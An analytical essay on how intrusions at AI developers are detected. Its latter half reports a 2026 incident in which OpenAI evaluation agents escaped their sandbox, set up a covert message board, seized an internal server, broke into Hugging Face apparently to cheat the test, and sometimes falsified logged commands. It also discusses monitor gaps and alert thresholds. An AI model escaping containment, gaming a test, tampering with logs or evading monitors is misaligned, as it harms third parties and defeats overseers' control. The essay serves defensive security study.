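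On May 31, 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed a break-in. Earlier that week its staff had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, a service on which customers run small AI applications. Customers store secrets there, such as the access tokens that let an application use other systems. Hugging Face suspected that the intruder had accessed some of these secrets. It revoked some tokens, advised customers to replace theirs, and brought in outside forensic specialists.

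The company did not say in its statement when the intrusion began or what signal revealed it. Revoking tokens limits what an intruder can do next, but it can't undo what the intruder did while the tokens still worked. The break-in was at the customers' supplier, so their own logs could at best have shown somebody using a stolen token, which would have looked like activity by their own application.

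The third case involved many victims. Ray, open-source software that spreads AI jobs over many machines, accepted jobs without requiring a login. Anyscale, the company behind it, regarded this as a design decision because it expected customers to run Ray only inside a protected network, but many did not. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that intruders had been using exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023, mainly to mine cryptocurrency, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which the intruders limited their processor use to attract less attention.

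These clusters should have been isolated from the internet and should have required a login, but they had neither protection. Because Anyscale disputed that the missing login was a vulnerability, some scanning tools did not report it, and a team that relied on one of those tools could have thought its cluster was safe.

### The dates side by side

| Case | Activity began | First known signal | Who noticed | When the defender acted | Became public |
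|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 21, 2022 | Upload on December 2, 2023 | Google | Interview on December 8, 2023; laptop locked about December 29 | March 2024 |
| ByteDance | June 2024, as alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Dismissal in August 2024 | October 2024 |
| Beijing company | September 3, 2024 | System fault after 17 hours | Maintenance staff | September 4, 2024 | By August 2026 |
| European supercomputers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | First closures on May 11, 2020 | May 2020 |
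| Hugging Face | Unknown | Unknown | Its own staff | By May 31, 2024 | May 31, 2024 |
| ShadowRay | September 2023 or earlier | Unknown | Oligo, an outside company | Unknown for most victims | March 2024 |

Detection delays can be calculated only for the Google case (587 days) and the Beijing case (17 hours). Averaging them would be pointless because the two acts were not equally noticeable. Wang's deletion in Beijing broke things that other people were using, so someone was bound to notice, while Ding's copying at Google left every file in place.

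### Would a lower threshold have helped?

None of these accounts describes an intruder who would have triggered an alarm if the alert threshold had been slightly lower. In three of the cases, too little is public to rule this out. In the cases with more detail, security failed for other reasons.

Ding's uploads were tiny: prosecutors showed the jury evidence about more than 2,000 pages, which would probably fit in less than a gigabyte. For the hypothetical researcher who downloads 40 GB on an average day, uploading all those pages at once would have raised the anomaly score by less than 0.07. Neither a usable volume threshold nor a limit on outgoing data could catch this.

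Ding uploaded roughly three files a day on average to a personal account, if the higher count is right. Google might have caught this with an alert whenever someone with access to chip designs sent documents of any size to a private account. How many innocent employees this would have flagged depends on how often Google's staff use private accounts at work, which isn't public. It is also unclear why Google detected the December 2023 upload but not the earlier ones. Google may have improved its detector, or Ding may have been less careful.

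By December 8 the threshold no longer mattered, because the alarm had gone off and an investigator was interviewing Ding. Google did not search his history until three weeks later, when it apparently found the old uploads quickly. An earlier search would not have recovered files that had left the network months before. But The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Ding downloaded files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. That puts the download after the interview, when a search could still have made a difference.

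A search like this takes less work than lowering a threshold, which adds work every day, because a team has to search someone's history only when it has confirmed that the person sent out confidential files. But the search requires old logs. The last of the early uploads was 241 days old when Google looked, so a company that deletes its logs after 90 days, as many of Mandiant's clients do, would have found only the December upload and might have believed Ding's explanation.

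The borrowed badge caused a smaller problem of the same kind by adding a false record to the telemetry. An analyst checking whether Ding had come to work would have wrongly concluded that he had. If he had also logged in from China on those days, the logins would have contradicted the badge records, and Google's system should have raised an alert. Prosecutors do not mention one. Ding may have stayed offline, or there may have been an alert that nobody followed up.

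The interference at ByteDance probably looked like ordinary work. Wan and colleagues counted about a hundred manual restarts a day by engineers on a training platform at the same company, so a few more interrupted jobs would not stand out. An alert threshold low enough to catch them would also flag many of the research staff. Checking who owns an interrupted job is a better test than counting interruptions. If Tian's version is true, a rule that reports any account stopping somebody else's job should have caught him, with few false alarms except those from administrators. If ByteDance's version is true, the team needed a second person to approve changes to shared code and a record of who made each change.

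Almost any alarm would have helped in Beijing. The deletion removed about 5.2 terabytes an hour on average, so if the pace was steady, stopping it after one hour would have saved about 84 of the 89 terabytes. A threshold on the amount deleted is still a poor choice, because training clusters routinely delete terabytes of old checkpoints. The login was a better signal. Wang's department no longer had any reason to use that cluster, so its accounts, like a honeypot, should normally have had no logins, and alerting on a single one would have produced very few false alarms. Closing the accounts would have been even simpler.

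The supercomputer intruders logged in with real users' credentials, from academic networks that those users might well have used themselves. If a centre raised an alert for every unfamiliar location, most alerts would be false alarms caused by researchers attending conferences. Heavy processor use doesn't indicate an intrusion either, because supercomputers are normally busy, even at night. A second identity check at login would probably have protected better against stolen credentials than any change to the alerts.

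Many ShadowRay victims could not have set a threshold on user behaviour because their systems required no login. There was no identity to compare with past behaviour, and a stranger's job arrived in the same way as a colleague's. A team could have watched for unusual processor use, but the later intruders had evidently anticipated this. An inventory of which machines could be reached from the internet would have revealed the problem before any intruder found it, without a model of normal activity. Hugging Face never said when its intrusion began, so it is not possible to tell whether its staff could have noticed it sooner.

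### How cases become public

One well-documented case is enough to show that a defence can fail in a particular way. The Ding case, for example, showed that logging file transfers is not sufficient to stop an insider. But even many such cases can't show how often these failures happen, because each became public for reasons unrelated to how typical it was.

Ding's case is public because prosecutors charged him. ByteDance waited two months after dismissing its intern to make a public statement, and made one only after the story had spread on WeChat. Without that leak, the dismissal might have stayed between the company and his university. The supercomputing centres had to explain to thousands of researchers why they couldn't log in, and Hugging Face needed its customers to replace their tokens. Oligo sells security software and benefits when people read about attacks. This affects which attacks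 get a name and a campaign report, though it doesn't make Oligo's findings wrong.

This kind of selection can badly distort estimates of how quickly intrusions are detected. Suppose AI developers suffer 100 intrusions, catch 80 of them on the first day and find the other 20 only after months. A company that locks an account within an hour has little reason to tell anyone, so perhaps one in 40 of the quick catches becomes public, compared with half of the slow ones. Outsiders would then hear about two quick catches and ten slow ones, and would conclude that five in six intrusions go unnoticed for months, when the true share is one in five.

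The record can also be biased in the other direction, because thefts that leave few signs are the most likely to be missing from it. Four of the six cases involved something conspicuous: broken experiments, missing data or stolen computing time. None was a known theft of a leading developer's model weights by a foreign state, which the strictest defences are meant to prevent. This is only weak evidence that such thefts don't happen, since several of RAND's experts knew of state operations that had stayed secret, and a victim that discovered a theft might have reasons not to disclose it.

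Successful defences are equally hard to see. When an access rule blocks an employee, the attempt is logged but doesn't make the news, so collections of cases nearly always make defences look worse than they are. NCSA avoided part of this problem by opening its attack reports to researchers, including reports of routine incidents. An AI developer could do something similar without revealing its methods by publishing the number of confirmed incidents each year, how its staff learned of each one, and how many days that took.

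## The July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on hacking tasks when the AI agents left their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find a way to cheat on the test. Both companies have since published a good deal about which alarms went off and when, and OpenAI has also described what its staff decided after each one.

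### Three warnings at OpenAI

The main source for OpenAI's side is its incident report, published on August 26, 2026. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model.

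Agents in the research environment were supposed to work separately, but many could install software from the same internal server. On May 12 an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on that server, and over the following weeks the server became an improvised message board. By May 26 agents had also used it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not say which team it was or whether the team told anyone in security.

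The next warning came on Saturday, June 27, when a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a type of network scan. Agents had taken administrator control of the software server the evening before. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a base for reaching other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

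OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are likely to scan networks, so staff who see a sweep from such a test have some reason to treat it as benign. But the responders had also found a message board shared by agents that were meant to work separately, and the board was not part of the test.

Late on July 4 the server failed under the agents' activity. Another alert followed on Sunday, July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early the next day. The agents had controlled the old server for nine days, and OpenAI recognised this only after it failed.

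Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The June 27 responders, however, had already connected the board to the evaluation. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again. Later that day they started a new message board.

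Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI's report mentions no alert between July 8, when the agents regained internet access, and July 19, although the agents ran into security controls during that time. On July 9, for example, the network blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet before the agent found another route. A blocked connection normally leaves a log record, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone looked at it. Alerting on every blocked connection might have produced too many false alarms to be useful, because ordinary programs often try to download things they don't need.

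Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent system had broken into its systems, and that Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests by accounts associated with the internal server. Staff connected the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets. Some were credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so a longer delay might have put the tool at risk.

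On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The responders contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. The companies realised from this overlap that they were probably investigating the same incident.

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on July 19, which was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in had ended six days earlier, and OpenAI found it because agents later did something else that set off an alarm. Without that alarm, Hugging Face might well have identified OpenAI first, since its investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

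### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its main count of about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. Many of the early actions took place on other companies' systems. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face, according to a passage reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

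According to OpenAI's report, the first disclosure of internal data from a Hugging Face machine was at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Hugging Face therefore took at most about 58 hours to detect the intrusion. That is short compared with the 14-day median in Mandiant's investigations, but these intruders went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. To prevent that, Hugging Face would have had to recognise the intrusion and respond before Sunday morning.

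Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes how the company runs anomaly detection on its security telemetry and uses a language model to separate signals that deserve attention from everyday noise. The company says that correlating these signals revealed the compromise.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's second-hand summary of the July 27 reconstruction, gives a less flattering account. It reports that several layers of defence produced signals, including the software that monitors running programs and the system that collects security logs. But the severity of the alerts was not raised as it should have been, and the signals were not combined into one picture during the attack.

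Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came too late. Neither explains what the language model did with the earliest signals. It may have rated them too low, which would require fixing the model, or it may have sent them to a queue that nobody was reading that weekend, which would require a change in staffing. The fact that Hugging Face found this intrusion therefore doesn't show how many others its triage would dismiss.

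The number of actions made the defenders' work harder. According to noze, there were 7,677 on July 11 alone, or one every 11 seconds, and most of them failed. In the passages that skybrian reproduces, Hugging Face says its defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems, with the successful path hidden among the failures. The failures could also have helped detection, because a legitimate job rarely fails in dozens of different ways within an hour. A detector that added up weak alerts by machine or account would have had many alerts to combine.

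Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This addresses the weekend problem, but only for signals already rated high-severity. If noze's account is right, the signals from July 11 and 12 did not have that rating, so the new rule alone would not have paged anyone. The system would also have to raise the severity rating when several weak signals concern the same machine or service. Hugging Face says it also improved detection but gives no details.

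Language models were more clearly useful after the discovery. Hugging Face used them to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. A team that relies on a hosted model for triage should check in advance how it handles such material, because a refusal that is obvious during an investigation might make an alert disappear during automatic triage.

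### Which failures a lower threshold could have changed

The two histories contain three kinds of failure. Some activity took place where there was no suitable monitor, some alerts were never linked, and staff decided to tolerate at least one correct alert.

At the time, OpenAI's monitoring of its agents' reasoning mostly left out research jobs like this evaluation. The agents did little to hide their intentions in that reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a Redwood Research staff member, quotes one that was delighted to find the message board: "We've found other agents!" A monitor would not have needed a very sensitive setting to notice this. But no setting can detect anything where no monitor is running, so only wider coverage could have helped.

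The failure to connect alerts is more complicated because a system like Hugging Face's has separate thresholds for recording an alert and for paging someone. Lowering the recording threshold would have added weak signals to a system that already had too many to connect. Lowering the paging threshold might have woken a responder on Saturday, but it would also have woken people for every harmless alert with the same rating. Hugging Face has not said how many of those it gets in a normal week.

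OpenAI had a similar problem, but there different people each knew part of what had happened. One team had seen forbidden internet access in May, the responders in June had seen the message board, and the responders in July had seen a server under someone else's control. Anyone who knew all three facts would probably have hesitated to restart the evaluations on July 7, but more alerts wouldn't have brought those facts together.

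On June 27, the alert went off and the responders correctly identified its source, so a lower threshold would have made no difference. The failure was in the decision about what to do next. The July 5 alert led to a much stronger response, but it concentrated on the server and left the agents free to look for another way out.

It is harder to say what would have happened if OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on June 27. Staff might have investigated and found the June 26 compromise a week sooner. They might also have repaired the server, restarted the test and faced the same problem again, as they did in July. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a model that had been in training while the message board and internet access were available, so stopping one evaluation would not have removed what that model had already learned.

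All three of OpenAI's recorded alerts (June 27, July 5 and July 19) came on weekends, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. This is probably a coincidence, since the agents had no reason to wait for staff to go home. The timing still matters for staffing, because agents keep working when the fewest people are available to make difficult decisions.

### Would the new monitor have caught it?

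OpenAI claims that its expanded monitoring of agents' reasoning would have caught the "initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The timeline is consistent with this. About 76 hours passed between the agents' first internet access on July 8 and the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face machine, so even a monitor that took two days to react could have given a day's warning. One that paged someone within an hour of the internet access would have given three days' warning, so either OpenAI is being cautious or the activity it has in mind came later. Its report doesn't specify the activity.

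The number of agents involved also makes the claim plausible. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 had found the board within a few hours of its first message. If a monitor recognised misconduct in only one agent in 20, and its misses were independent, it would still have had a 92% chance of flagging at least one of the first 50. The misses probably wouldn't be independent, because the agents discussed the same things in similar words, but the monitor would still have had many chances to detect misconduct.

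The claim is much weaker evidence of how well the monitor performs in general. OpenAI says that hindsight helped it improve the recall of its retrospective reviews, meaning the share of such behaviour that those reviews find, but it doesn't say whether it made the same improvements to the live monitor. If it did, the test resembles the data snooping that Arp and colleagues found in detector research, since the designers already knew what the attack looked like. Recognising the July agents after studying them for a month is easier than recognising the next group, which may behave differently.

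OpenAI also reports no false positive rate, so the claim would be true even of a monitor that paged the security team about every evaluation. The same problem affects OpenAI's claim that the filters on its public products would have flagged the ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. They presumably would have, but ExploitGym asks models to write attacks, so the filters would probably also flag an agent that followed the rules. The difficult task in this setting is distinguishing authorised from unauthorised hacking.

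OpenAI's coding tool has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This comparison is more relevant than the previous one, and stricter because it concerns particular actions, but OpenAI again doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged.

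No outsider appears to have checked the claim about the monitor. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 full transcripts, but its review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned changes. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they had run, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. The two statements may concern different records. If OpenAI is right, the monitor would have received the real commands, but somebody should test this separately, because a monitor that relies on a falsified record can miss an attack at any threshold.

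In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters objects more broadly that detecting misbehaviour in one agent's record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of records. He concludes that monitoring agents' reasoning offers little practical protection. That seems too strong, given METR's evidence that hundreds of agents were openly discussing the attack. But he is right that OpenAI has shown only that it can detect misbehaviour in individual records, which is easier. It could show that its alerts are useful at scale by running the monitor, with its settings fixed, on several weeks of ordinary evaluations and publishing how many times it paged someone. OpenAI has already reviewed millions of records from past training and evaluation runs, so it probably has most of the material it needs.

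### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. The most severe alerts, such as those about a violated security boundary, page responders at any hour, and the responders can end the experiment. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is working on a system that would stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

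On June 27 the evaluation continued because nobody on call thought it had to stop. The new rule reverses that default for severe cases, which now stop unless someone can show that they are harmless.

The rule could have triggered a pause on July 19 30 minutes after the 12:03 alert, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. However, the alerts in June and July came from a conventional security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It is unclear whether the rule now also covers alerts from the security tool.

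It is also unclear what counts as a false positive. The June 27 alert was correct, since a port sweep had taken place. If staff may call an alert false because the activity came from an authorised hacking test, the same evaluation could continue under the new rule. OpenAI's planned list of escalation triggers, which it was still developing in August, may prevent this. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the June responders had seen signs of both.

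The rule also makes false alarms more expensive. As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluation launches 30,000 agents over six days, consistent with the "tens of thousands" that METR reports. None of them misbehaves, but the monitor wrongly issues a severe page for one agent in 1,000, so the responders get 30 pages. They clear 20 in time and pause work for the other ten. If each pause idles 500 GPUs for four hours at $3 per GPU-hour, it costs $6,000, and the ten pauses cost $60,000.

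With one false page per 100 agents, there would be 300 pages and 100 pauses, costing $600,000. At half an hour per page, one team would need 150 hours to check them all, more than the 144 hours in six days. The responders could no longer examine each alert properly and would be under pressure to declare alerts false to keep research moving. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives even without a 30-minute deadline.

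A single pause still costs little compared with the damage it might prevent. If a break-in at another company would cost $10 million, a $6,000 pause is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about one in 1,700. Few responders could establish within half an hour that the chance is lower than that, which is a good argument for pausing by default. Training jobs also stop and restart routinely, so a short pause mostly means idle time rather than lost work. The rule becomes unworkable only if severe pages are frequent, and OpenAI hasn't published how many it gets.

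Stopping after a real incident is far more disruptive. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI immediately paused frontier-model work in its research clusters wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each job before restarting it, and in August the company was still holding back its largest planned training run. A team that remembers those weeks may pause too readily for a while. That is probably better than pausing too rarely, but the habit could fade after months of only false alarms.

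### Detection delays in the 2026 agent incidents

OpenAI's report covers several episodes besides the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic also disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic found these incidents while reviewing past evaluation runs. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April.

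| Activity | Began | Recognised | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents at OpenAI | May 12 | Around May 26, by one team | About two weeks |
| Agents' control of OpenAI's internal server | June 26 | July 5 | Nine days |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 | At most 58 hours |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at OpenAI | July 8 | July 20 | 12 days |
| Later attack on OpenAI's own systems | July 19 | July 19 | Less than 18 hours |
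| Anthropic's evaluation incidents | From April | By the end of July | Up to three or four months |

The tool at OpenAI flagged the port sweep within about a day of the agents taking over the server, but eight more days passed before anyone realized the agents controlled it. A faster detector could have shortened that nine-day delay by one day at most.

Detection time for the Hugging Face intrusion also has to be measured from different dates for the two companies. OpenAI could have recognised the problem on July 8, when its agents reached the internet. Hugging Face had no internal intrusion to find until three days later, yet it recognised the problem a week before OpenAI did. Hugging Face had an advantage because the agents' activity was foreign to its systems, whereas at OpenAI the same agents were supposed to be hacking something.

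Anthropic's delay is the longest because detection came from a review of old records. Such a review can find incidents that raised no alert, but the delay depends on when someone decides to do one.
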